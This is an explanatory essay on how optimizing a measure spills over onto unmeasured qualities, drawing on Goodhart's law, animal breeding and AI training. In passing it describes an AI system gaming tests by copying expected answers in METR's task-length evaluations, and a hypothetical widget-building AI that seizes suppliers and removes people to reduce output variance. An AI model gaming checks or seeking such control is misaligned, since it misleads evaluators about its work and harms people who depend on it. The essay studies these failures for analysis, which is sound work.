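# When optimizing one measure improves qualities nobody measured: the causal structures behind it

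## What it means for an unmeasured quality to rise with a measure

A measure (M) is a quantity that somebody scores and tries to increase, such as a pupil's examination mark or the share of programming problems that an AI model solves. The goal (G) is what the person who chose the measure wants, which is seldom the number itself. For example, a school board looks at examination marks because it wants educated pupils. An unmeasured quality (Q) is a property that matters to someone but isn't part of the score, such as whether pupils enjoy reading or whether other programmers can follow the model's code. The goal may itself be an unmeasured quality, since people would hardly need a stand-in for a goal they could score directly.

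A spillover is the change in an unmeasured quality that comes from optimizing the measure. It is benign if the quality improves and harmful if it worsens. A runner who trains for a faster five-kilometre time usually also lowers her resting heart rate, which her race time doesn't measure. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will probably get shorter calls and worse answers. A pupil who memorizes last year's exam may gain marks while learning nothing else useful, in which case the spillover is about zero.

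Much of the writing on AI risk suggests that a powerful system optimizing an incomplete objective will drive whatever the objective leaves out to bad values, as in the call centre example. But cases like the runner's are also common, so the argument must depend on some condition that her case does not meet.

### The omitted-variables argument

*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay on the website Edge, argued that the mythology around AI did more damage than the algorithms. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, replied that the worry was about machines that make high-quality decisions, whether or not they are conscious. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those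 variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted the passage as a description of its own position.

Optimizing a measure often, but not always, pushes variables missing from the objective to extremes. If such a variable has no connection with the variables that count, every value of it is equally good for the score, so optimization doesn't push it either way. A missing variable moves to an extreme only when that helps the score, and it moves in whichever direction helps. For example, a factory owner who maximizes output may let the air get filthy because filters cost money, but train the workers well because skilled workers produce more, though neither clean air nor skill is part of the objective.

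*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the argument into a theorem with explicit assumptions. In its model, a human wants more of each of L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes fewer than L of them. A constraint function limits which states of the world are possible. It is strictly increasing in every attribute, so each extra unit of any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

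Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed budget to raise a mentioned attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final. They add that this outcome need not be bad overall. Their second theorem gives the condition for serious loss. If, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded, endless gains in one attribute can never make up for endless losses in another. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, provided that an unmentioned attribute's minimum is low enough.

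They illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, for example, that nothing can fall below zero and that the platform starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). Utility is 16. As the robot shifts the mix, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

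Diversity and well-being fell from the first step, even while total utility was still rising. Optimizing a measure can therefore advance a goal while harming particular qualities, so the two effects are worth examining separately.

The first theorem depends on the swap, which works only because the unmentioned attributes compete with the mentioned ones for the same budget. Without that competition, the result can reverse. Suppose M is the number of parcels a delivery firm carries in a day, Q is the state of repair of its vans, and M can never exceed Q, which can be at most 10. Lowering Q then frees nothing that would raise M, and the firm can reach its highest M of 10 only if Q is also 10. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply here because its assumption fails. The benefit to Q is limited, though, because repairs cost money and a firm that cares only about parcels will stop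 repairing its vans once further repairs would not let it carry more parcels.

A different reply to Russell concerns how far the optimizer goes. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says it is "not immediately obvious" that his sentence is true, and argues that its truth depends on whether the objective demands unusual values. In the post's example, an AI system builds widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields 10^60. Maximizing the number therefore favours taking over the world. A target of 15 seems to require nothing worse than efficient production, and the other variables could stay roughly where they were.

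The post then finds a hole in its own reassurance. Let v be the number of widgets and let the system's utility be −(v − 15)². In a world with random disturbances, the expected utility of a policy is

−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)².

Ordinary methods bring the second term to zero. The first term, the variance of v, keeps improving as the system makes output steadier, which could mean building excess capacity, seizing control of suppliers and removing people who might interfere. A modest target for v therefore includes an ambitious target for its variance that is easy to miss. Both how hard someone optimizes and exactly what they optimize matter, but predicting which way an omitted quality will move also requires knowing how it depends on the measure.

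### Four ways to connect a measure and a quality

The simplest way to get a benign spillover is through a shared cause, A, that raises both the measure, M, and the unmeasured quality, Q. In a diagram, arrows run from A to M and from A to Q, with none between M and Q. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the case of a teacher whose pupils sit two tests with correlated results. If she trains skills that help with tests in general, she works on a cause of both scores, even if the school looks at only one. The benefit depends on how she raises the score that counts. She could also do it by changing the marks, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and the pupils would learn nothing. A way of raising M that does not affect Q is a measure-specific route, S.

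Alternatively, the measure may itself be a cause of the goal, with an arrow from M to G. A health official who raises the share of children vaccinated against measles can expect fewer cases, and it makes little difference whether she does it with reminders, home visits or longer opening hours. Falsifying the records would not help, because it would raise the recorded share without vaccinating any more children.

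Something that truly causes a desired outcome can still be a poor target for optimization. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a learning agent with a terminal goal, which the designer values, and an instrumental goal, valuable only as a means to it. The designer's reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental goal one twentieth of the reward for the terminal one. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward along that path is low. Under the paper's conditions, the policy with the highest average reward is to stay at the instrumental goal and never move on to the terminal goal, even though the first leads to the second.

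In other cases, M and Q each raise the other. A child who reads faster gets through more books and learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes the next book quicker to read. Economists call two activities complements when doing more of one makes the other easier or more productive. Someone optimizing M then has a selfish reason to look after Q, at least as long as Q keeps helping M.

In the fourth arrangement, M and Q compete for the same hours, money or attention, so more of one makes the other harder to produce. Economists call them substitutes. The call centre is an example, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this arrangement throughout.

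Real cases mix these. A teacher who drills for one test uses up hours she could have given to music (competition) and may also teach her pupils to concentrate (a shared cause of success in both). The spillover onto music is the net of these two effects, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative just from knowing that the school does not test music.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

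Trouble with measures is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Scott Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment theory, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the name covers at least four different mechanisms, and he illustrated each with a basketball example.

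- Regressional Goodhart: choosing for a high measure also chooses for the gap between measure and goal, so that although height helps in basketball, the best player stood only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.
- Causal Goodhart: where the measure and the goal correlate but the measure does not cause the goal, raising the measure may leave the goal unchanged, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and starts practising.
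- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme values of the measure, the world may differ from the ordinary one in which people observed the correlation, as with Robert Wadlow, at 8 feet 11 inches the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial Goodhart: using a measure gives other people a reason to tie their own aims to it, so that aspiring professional players might simply lie about their height.

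*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law at all. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign of the four variants in his taxonomy, because the candidate with the highest measure is still the best bet.

Adversarial Goodhart needs no separate causal structure when the question is about spillovers. Manheim and Garrabrant call the typical case the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. More generally, another agent finds and acts on a cause of the measure that the person in charge had overlooked. That cause is a measure-specific route (S), and adversaries matter because they are good at finding such routes.

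Goodhart's law is also a weaker claim than people sometimes think. It describes the collapse of a statistical relationship between two quantities, and that relationship can weaken while both quantities rise. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that when a teacher trains general test skills, the two scores will probably correlate less afterwards, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off than if she had done nothing.

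### A small model with numbers

A model with three ingredients makes it possible to calculate some of this. Imagine a large pool of candidates, which could be job applicants or AI models. Each has a measure and an unmeasured quality:

M = A + S

Q = A + T

A is the shared cause, such as general ability. S is everything that raises only the measure, including memorized answers and luck on the day. T is everything that raises only the quality. The three are independent, meaning knowing one gives no information about the others. Each has an average of zero, so a negative value means below average, and each has a variance of 0.5.

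Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. It is the mean of the squared distances from that average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts the spread back in the original units; for A, S and T it is about 0.71. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, so M has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as does Q. A candidate with M = 2 is therefore two standard deviations above average.

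Correlation describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (one falls exactly in step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise exactly in step). To compute it, one averages the product of the two quantities' distances from their averages and divides by both standard deviations. Here the product is

(A + S)(A + T) = A² + AT + SA + ST.

The last three terms average to zero because the ingredients are independent. The average of A² is the variance of A, which is 0.5. Both standard deviations are 1, so M and Q correlate at 0.5.

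That is a respectable correlation, but candidates with the same score can still differ greatly in the unmeasured quality. One candidate has A = 1.0, S = −0.3 and T = 0.2, which gives M = 0.7 and Q = 1.2. Another has A = −0.1, S = 0.8 and T = 0.1, which gives M = 0.7 and Q = 0. Only the first is above average in the unmeasured quality.

A correlation of 0.5 can also arise without a shared cause. Suppose the measure acts on the quality directly, with Q = 0.5M + E, where E is an independent influence with an average of zero and a variance of 0.75. If M again has a variance of 1, Q has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the two correlate at 0.5, as before. If all the variables follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), nobody could tell the two models apart from M and Q scores alone, however many they had. The models differ in what happens when someone changes M. In the shared-cause model,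 raising every candidate's M by 1 through S leaves Q unchanged, while in the direct model, raising M by 1 by any means raises Q by 0.5.

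## Picking high scorers versus changing scores

An employer who wants faster typists can hire the applicants with the best typing speeds or send her current staff on a typing course. Hiring is selection, which means choosing people who already score high on the measure, while the course is an intervention, which means acting on people to raise their scores. Both methods can produce the same average speed, but they can have very different effects on qualities she doesn't test.

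### The same rise in M by different routes

Suppose A, S and T in the model all follow a normal distribution, M has a standard deviation of 1, and someone picks the top 1% of candidates by M. Those candidates have M scores above about 2.33, with an average of about 2.67. A and S contribute equally to the variation in M, so each accounts for half of that average, or about 1.33. T has no influence on M, so it still averages zero in the chosen group. The group's mean Q is therefore about 1.33, which is well above average, even though nobody measured Q and no candidate changed.

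Suppose someone raises M by 2.67 in ordinary candidates, whose M and Q average zero. If she does it only by raising S, for instance by handing out the answers, mean Q stays at zero. If she does it only by raising A, making the candidates more able, mean Q rises by 2.67, twice as much as under selection.

The other model, in which M acts directly on Q (Q = 0.5M + E), gives a different pattern:

| How mean M reaches 2.67 | Mean Q if A causes both | Mean Q if M causes Q |
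|---|---|---|
| Picking the top 1% by M | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Raising M through S | 0 | 1.33 |
| Raising M through A | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Picking the top 1% gives the same result in both models. A firm that hires by test score could find for decades that high scorers also have the unmeasured quality, and still not know whether coaching people for the test would improve that quality. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* makes a similar argument about AI systems. Analysts often check whether a stand-in measure correlates with the quantity they care about, but that doesn't show whether improving the measure will keep improving that quantity as the optimization gets stronger.

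### When causal Goodhart appears and when it doesn't

Causal Goodhart is raising M through S without improving Q. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant explains that this can happen when the goal causes the measure or when something else causes both. One of his examples is eating caviar to become rich. Someone looking for rich people could do fairly well by picking caviar eaters, but buying caviar for a poor man won't make him richer.

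Garrabrant argues that one can tell causal Goodhart from the other variants because it goes away when one samples a world in which the measure happens to be high, instead of causing the measure to be high. Regressional Goodhart remains, which is why the top 1% average 2.67 on M but only 1.33 on Q. In his example, one chooses between algorithms by their results on some test inputs when the aim is good results on random inputs. The choice does not change how any algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise.

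That reassurance applies only to the person choosing. A hospital that picks diagnostic software by benchmark score is only selecting, but the developers may have trained their products on the benchmark's own questions. If so, they intervened through S before the hospital saw any scores, and a high score is much weaker evidence than it used to be of how well the software works on real patients.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three kinds by where the intervention takes place. Two of them correspond to the teacher who changes the marks and the teacher who trains general test skills. In the third, someone intervenes on a variable on the causal path from the goal to the measure. Suppose a restaurant's good food brings long queues, and the queues put it on a city guide's list of popular places. An owner who pays people to queue outside may get the restaurant onto the list without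 improving the food.

Manheim and Garrabrant count training general skills as a Goodhart effect only because it weakens the correlation between the two scores, but the weaker correlation matters to anyone who selects candidates afterwards. Suppose a teacher brings every candidate's A to exactly 2.67. Mean M and mean Q are then both 2.67, but the correlation between M and Q has dropped from 0.5 to zero because only S and T still vary. If someone then picks the top 1% by M, mean M rises by about another 1.89 (2.67 times 0.71, the standard deviation of S) and mean Q stays the same. So selecting on M improves Q only while the candidates still differ in A.

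This may also explain an apparent conflict in the literature. A reward model is an AI model that predicts how people would rate an answer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that reward models are used because checking whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes people a lot of careful work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so longer answers tend to be better. The reward model learns to give credit for length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers of no higher quality. The paper calls this causal Goodhart, but the example involves selection, and Garrabrant says causal Goodhart cannot occur under selection.

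The two accounts are compatible if the correlation comes from one set of answers and the selection takes place in another. Informativeness probably varies a lot across answers by many writers, but it may hardly vary among a hundred attempts by one model at one question. In that case, the longest attempt is usually the one with the most padding. Selecting on one measure improves a correlated quality only if the correlation holds among the candidates being selected from.

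*On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, concludes that when a model learns from causally related variables without taking the causal relations into account, the proxy it optimizes can diverge from the true goal. The paper distinguishes three structures for studying this, which are the classic confounding factor (a shared cause), "mirror confounding", which they present as new, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each structure contains a true goal, a proxy metric and covariates (the features the model learns from), and some also contain hidden variables. In the example about long answers, length would be a covariate and informativeness a hidden variable.

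### Selection repeated over generations

Animal breeding combines selection with a lasting change to the population. A breeder picks parents with a high measure and does nothing to the parents themselves, but their offspring differ from the previous generation, and she can then select among the offspring. Breeders have long had a formula for what this does to traits they ignore. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give it as follows, for a breeder who selects on trait 1 and ignores trait 2:

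change in trait 2 per generation = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the population average on trait 1. It is 2.67 if the breeder uses only the top 1%. The heritability of a trait, h², is the share of its variance that comes from genetic differences between animals, and h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r, is the correlation between the genetic influences on the two traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. Every factor except r is positive, so the sign of r determines whether the ignored trait improves or gets worse.

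The A, S and T model is a special case. If all three ingredients were fully heritable, h₁ and h₂ would be 1, r would be 0.5, and the formula would give 2.67 × 0.5 = 1.33, the same as picking the top 1% once.

In practice heritability is well below 1, and then the correlation that a farmer can see may even have the wrong sign. Rauw and colleagues write the observed correlation as

h₁h₂ × (genetic correlation) + e₁e₂ × (environmental correlation),

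where e is the square root of 1 − h². Suppose a farmer wants heavier sheep and keeps no records of their resistance to disease. Both traits have a heritability of 0.25. The genetic correlation is −0.4, because genes for fast growth leave less energy for the immune system. The environmental correlation is +0.4, because good pasture makes sheep both heavy and healthy. The observed correlation is then 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2.

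If the farmer buys the heaviest 1% of sheep, their resistance will be about 0.53 standard deviations above average (2.67 × 0.2). But if he breeds only from those sheep, their lambs' resistance will be about 0.27 standard deviations below average (2.67 × 0.25 × −0.4), assuming the lambs grow up in ordinary conditions.

The harm can be too small for a farmer to notice in his own herd in one generation. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* reports a heritability of only 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period, and a genetic correlation of −0.18 with protein yield. If protein yield has a heritability of 0.3 and the selection intensity is 2, the formula gives a loss of about 0.04 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations at the same rate, the loss is about 0.4. It could be larger in practice,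 because breeders judge animals by the records of many relatives, which makes selection more accurate than the formula assumes.

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande put the theory into a form that covers any number of traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is a table with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For two traits, the change in trait 2 is G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

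Suppose both genetic variances are 1 and the covariance is −0.4. A breeder who selects only on trait 1, with β = (1, 0), improves it by 1 and worsens trait 2 by 0.4. If she also selects on trait 2 with half the weight, β = (1, 0.5), trait 1 improves by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a fifth less than before, and trait 2 improves by −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 instead of getting worse.

### What happened to cows and chickens

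American Holstein cattle are probably the best-documented case of a harmful spillover from selection. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, while cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. Breeders had no genetic evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate to select on until 2003.

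Feeding, housing and farm routines also changed over those forty years, and any of them might have reduced fertility. But the University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, under the same management as a line it selected for milk. Milk yield and pregnancy rate stayed level in the unselected line, while in the selected line milk rose and fertility fell much as they did nationally, so selection must account for most of the decline. Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near the parts of the genome that selection had altered. In those regions, the effects of gene variants on milk and on pregnancy rate were more negatively correlated than in the genome as a whole.

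Fertility also fell in British cows, though these figures have no comparison herd. Oltenacu and Broom (2010), in *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, report that the share of cows that became pregnant at first service fell from 56% in 1975–1982 to about 40% in 1995–1998. Not every experiment found a loss. Rauw and colleagues list a 16-year trial with Holsteins in which the time from calving to conception did not differ significantly in trend between the selected and control lines, and a 17-year trial with Jerseys in which the selected cows took 110 days and the controls 99. They also warn that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ between populations.

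Breeders have since changed what they select for, and some of the harm has reversed. In Norway, where breeders began selecting for resistance to mastitis (an infection of the udder), Oltenacu and Broom report that treated cases rose from 0.15 per cow per year in 1975 to 0.44 in 1994, then fell to 0.23 by 2002. Treatment rates also depend on how readily farmers call a vet, so breeding may not explain the whole fall. In the United States, daughter pregnancy rate has risen since 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* credits better management and a shift towards selecting for health and reproduction. American breeders seem to have put some weight on fertility, as the second β in the example does for the trait that was declining. The underlying conflict remains, since *Genetic Insights*, a newer study of first-time mothers in subtropical regions, still finds generally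 unfavourable genetic correlations between milk yield and fertility.

Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred one line of chickens for high body weight at eight weeks and another for low body weight. Weight was the only criterion, but the heavy line also became better at turning feed into growth, which saves farmers money. Its birds had a lower metabolic rate and more active digestive enzymes, and food passed through them faster.

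The chickens also show why it makes little sense to call a measure's side effects good or bad in general. In hens bred for high body weight, 17.1% of eggs were defective, against 2.4% in hens bred for low weight. Each unmeasured quality has its own entry in G, and a measure's entries can be positive for some qualities and negative for others.

Even for a single pair of traits, the result depends on which genes carry the improvement. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulated 50 generations of dairy cattle under several rules for choosing gene variants. The average genetic value for fertility rose from 244 to 689 on the simulation's scale when the rule favoured variants that help both milk and fertility, and fell from −153 to −412 when it favoured variants that help milk but hurt fertility. Variants that help both traits resemble A in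 the small model. Those that hurt fertility are worse than S, which has no effect on Q. In the first scenario, the correlation between the two traits' genetic values still declined, from about 0.65 to 0.34, much as it does when a teacher uses up the differences in A.

### Best-of-n sampling and gradient training

Developers of AI systems use both selection and intervention. Best-of-n sampling is pure selection. A model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If the answers followed the A, S and T model, the best of 100 would average about 2.51 on M and 1.25 on Q. The model that wrote the answers does not change, so its answers to other questions stay the same.

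Gradient training is an intervention. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, in whatever direction raises the score. It can therefore produce kinds of answer the model almost never gave before, including ones that raise M through S, and it can change behaviour on questions not used in training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is closer to breeding, because the system generates a batch of answers and training then changes the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely in the next batch.

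For a small training step, one can work out the spillover directly. Let θ be the list of parameters, and let M(θ) and Q(θ) be the model's average measure and average unmeasured quality. The gradient of M, written ∇M, lists how fast M changes as each parameter increases. A step of gradient ascent with a small step size η moves the parameters from θ to θ + η∇M. For small changes, the change in Q is approximately the sum, over all parameters, of how far each parameter moves times how fast Q responds to it. That sum is the inner product of ∇Q with the step, so

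change in Q ≈ η (∇M · ∇Q).

By the same reasoning, M itself changes by about η (∇M · ∇M), which is positive unless M is already flat.

Take a model with two parameters, x and y. Suppose ∇M = (3, 1), so that M responds three times as strongly to x as to y, and ∇Q = (1, −2). The inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. With η = 0.01, M rises by about 0.10 and Q by about 0.01, a small benign spillover. If ∇Q were (−1, 2), the inner product would be −1 and Q would fall by about 0.01. If it were (1, −3), the inner product would be zero and, to a first approximation, Q would not change.

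A small step up in M raises Q if the inner product is positive and lowers Q if it is negative. We can't infer the reason from the sign, because a shared cause and a direct effect of M on Q can both make the inner product positive.

If two gradients pointed in unrelated random directions in a model with a billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between them would typically be around 0.00003, and the spillover from a small step would be negligible. Optimizing M can noticeably raise or lower Q only if some parameters affect both.

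The result has the same form as Lande's. If the developers train on a weighted sum, w₁M + w₂Q, instead of M alone, Q changes by about η(w₁ ∇M · ∇Q + w₂ ∇Q · ∇Q). The weights correspond to β and the inner products to the entries in G. A developer who finds that training on M harms Q can therefore add some weight on Q, as the Norwegian breeders did, if she can measure Q.

The formula assumes that the parameters move exactly along ∇M, but many training methods rescale the step for each parameter separately. In the example where ∇M = (3, 1) and ∇Q = (1, −2), a method that moves x and y by 0.02 each still raises M by 0.08, but it lowers Q by 0.02 instead of raising it. Whether the spillover is benign or harmful can therefore depend on the training method, even with the same measure and starting point. For a rescaled step, the correct calculation is the inner product of ∇Q with the step actually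 taken.

The result is also only local. Suppose M = x and Q = 2x − x². At x = 0 the inner product is 2, so a small step helps Q. The inner product shrinks to zero at x = 1, where Q peaks at 1, and beyond that point each gain in M reduces Q. At x = 3, Q is −3, worse than at the start. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimizing an imperfect reward often improves performance on the true objective up to some critical point and then reduces it. Measuring the inner product at the start of training therefore gives only weak evidence about the end, and anyone relying on it would need to measure it again as training continues.

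## A shared cause: general competence

A pupil who wants a better mark in a history exam can study history or learn leaked answers. Studying makes her more knowledgeable and probably better at weighing evidence, which will help her in other subjects too. Learning the leaked answers raises her mark and little else. In the small model, studying raises the shared cause, A, and learning the leaked answers raises S. Whether the pressure to get a good mark also benefits her other subjects depends on how much she does of each.

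### How costs decide the route

Suppose again that M = A + S, but that the pupil can now raise either ingredient at a cost in effort. Each unit of M is worth p to her. Raising A costs ½k_A A² and raising S costs ½k_S S², where the constants k_A and k_S set how steeply the costs rise. The squares make each further unit dearer than the last, as when she starts with the easiest chapters. She chooses A and S to maximize

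p(A + S) − ½k_A A² − ½k_S S².

A little more A is worth p per unit and costs k_A A per unit, which is the derivative of ½k_A A². She gains by adding A as long as p is larger than k_A A, and she stops when the two are equal, so A = p/k_A. By the same reasoning, S = p/k_S. The share of the gain in M that comes through A is therefore

A/(A + S) = (p/k_A)/(p/k_A + p/k_S) = k_S/(k_A + k_S).

If the two routes take equal effort, the share is one half. If S takes a tenth as much effort as A, so that k_S is a tenth of k_A, the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If S takes ten times as much effort as A, the share is about 91%.

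Doubling the reward, p, doubles both A and S and leaves the split unchanged, so in this model stronger pressure doesn't by itself drive people towards shortcuts. That result depends on how the effort required rises with A and S. If each extra unit of A took a constant amount of effort, and so did each extra unit of S, she would use only the route that took less effort per unit. Shortcuts are also often limited. Suppose k_A = 1 and k_S = 0.1, but only some of the questions have leaked, so S can't exceed 2. With p = 1 she chooses A = 1 and S = 2, and a third of the gain comes through A. With p = 3 she chooses A = 3 and S = 2, so A's share rises to 60%.

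The formula A = p/k_A doesn't include k_S, which sets how much effort the shortcut takes. Easy access to leaked answers lowers A's share of the gain without lowering A, but only because the pupil can put in as much effort as she likes. Suppose her total effort is limited to 1, and k_A = 1. If k_S is also 1, she chooses A = 1 and S = 1. If k_S is 0.1, she chooses A = 0.43 and S = 4.26. Her mark more than doubles, from 2 to about 4.7, while her gain in ability falls by more than half. A pass mark has a similar effect. If she needs only M = 2, she chooses A = 1 when k_S is 1 and A = 0.18 when k_S is 0.1.

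Gradient training divides the gain in the same way, without anyone comparing the effort each route takes. Suppose one group of a model's parameters affects only A and another affects only S. A small training step of size η then raises A by η(∇A · ∇A) and S by η(∇S · ∇S). This is the same split as before, with k_A equal to 1/(∇A · ∇A) and k_S equal to 1/(∇S · ∇S). A route has a small k if a small change to the parameters raises the score a lot. If the gradient of S is three times as long as the gradient of A, 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the gain comes through A.

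Developers can change the split between shortcuts and ability by making shortcuts harder to use. They can keep the test questions secret, write new ones for each test or check how the model reached its answer. They can also make ability easier to gain, for example with better training data.

### Cheating in a test of task length

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found the measure-specific route in its own tests, in the form of cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In a June 2026 post, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not call any of its estimates for the model robust.

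The two figures differ by a factor of about 24 because of how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. A model might cheat on a programming task by, for example, finding and copying the answers the grading program expects. It then passes the check without doing the work, which raises M through S. A firm deciding how long a job to give the model would learn little from the 270-hour figure.

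These figures show that shortcuts were available and that the model used them often enough to change the result greatly. They don't show whether training taught the model to cheat or merely failed to prevent it. We can't work out the split between A and S from them, because time horizons don't add up the way A and S do in the small model. Counting cheating as failure also makes S less worthwhile, provided that the evaluators notice the cheating.

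### The general factor in language models

The argument so far assumes that something like A exists and can be raised. The main evidence for this comes from a pattern first found in people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. In human test batteries, a single statistical dimension usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to the review in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

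To look for such a dimension in language models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that each has a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the table one number can capture. If there are K benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, with r at least zero, the share is

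(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79, the share is about 81%. If the 12 are uncorrelated, it is 8%, but with four uncorrelated benchmarks it is 25%. So percentages from benchmark sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Several recent studies have found such a dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of frontier models (each is one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, using a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*,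 also found a general factor in data covering 65 models and 163 tasks.

Some of these studies come close to predicting an unmeasured quality. Zhu held back each of four benchmarks of paid professional work or software tool use in turn, and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven predicted 77% of the variance in the missing scores. A method with three factors predicted 81%, so information beyond overall ability improved the prediction slightly. Krumdick and colleagues used a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 tasks their method hadn't seen it attempt, with an average error below 7 percentage points.

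A model that scores well on a few benchmarks can therefore be expected to do well on many others, but not on everything that people find easy. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a test in which they search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes they have already found empty. People who could see their earlier moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. Several models scored near zero on the harder version when it was presented as images, even though the record of their moves was available to them. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the images. Scores on the new tests correlate positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but high benchmark scores don't always mean that a model can keep track of boxes in a picture.

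### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer compared models from successive periods on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. Reasoning models work through a long chain of steps before they answer. Krakauer warns that four models are too few for a statistical test.

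Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times to see how large a first component chance alone can produce. With eight models and four benchmarks, the first component explained more than 61% of the variance in one run out of twenty. With only four models, chance would produce even larger values. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with either a fairly strong general factor or none.

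The evidence for a smaller decline is stronger. On five benchmarks, the fifth being graduate-level science, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among seven models from the first period to 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Both values are well above what shuffling produces, but with only seven models in each group, the size of the drop is uncertain. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialize after they had all pursued larger models and more data. Ceiling effects may also have contributed. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

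Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% over the same period, so the weaker correlations don't mean that abilities got worse. The same was true of Manheim and Garrabrant's pupils.

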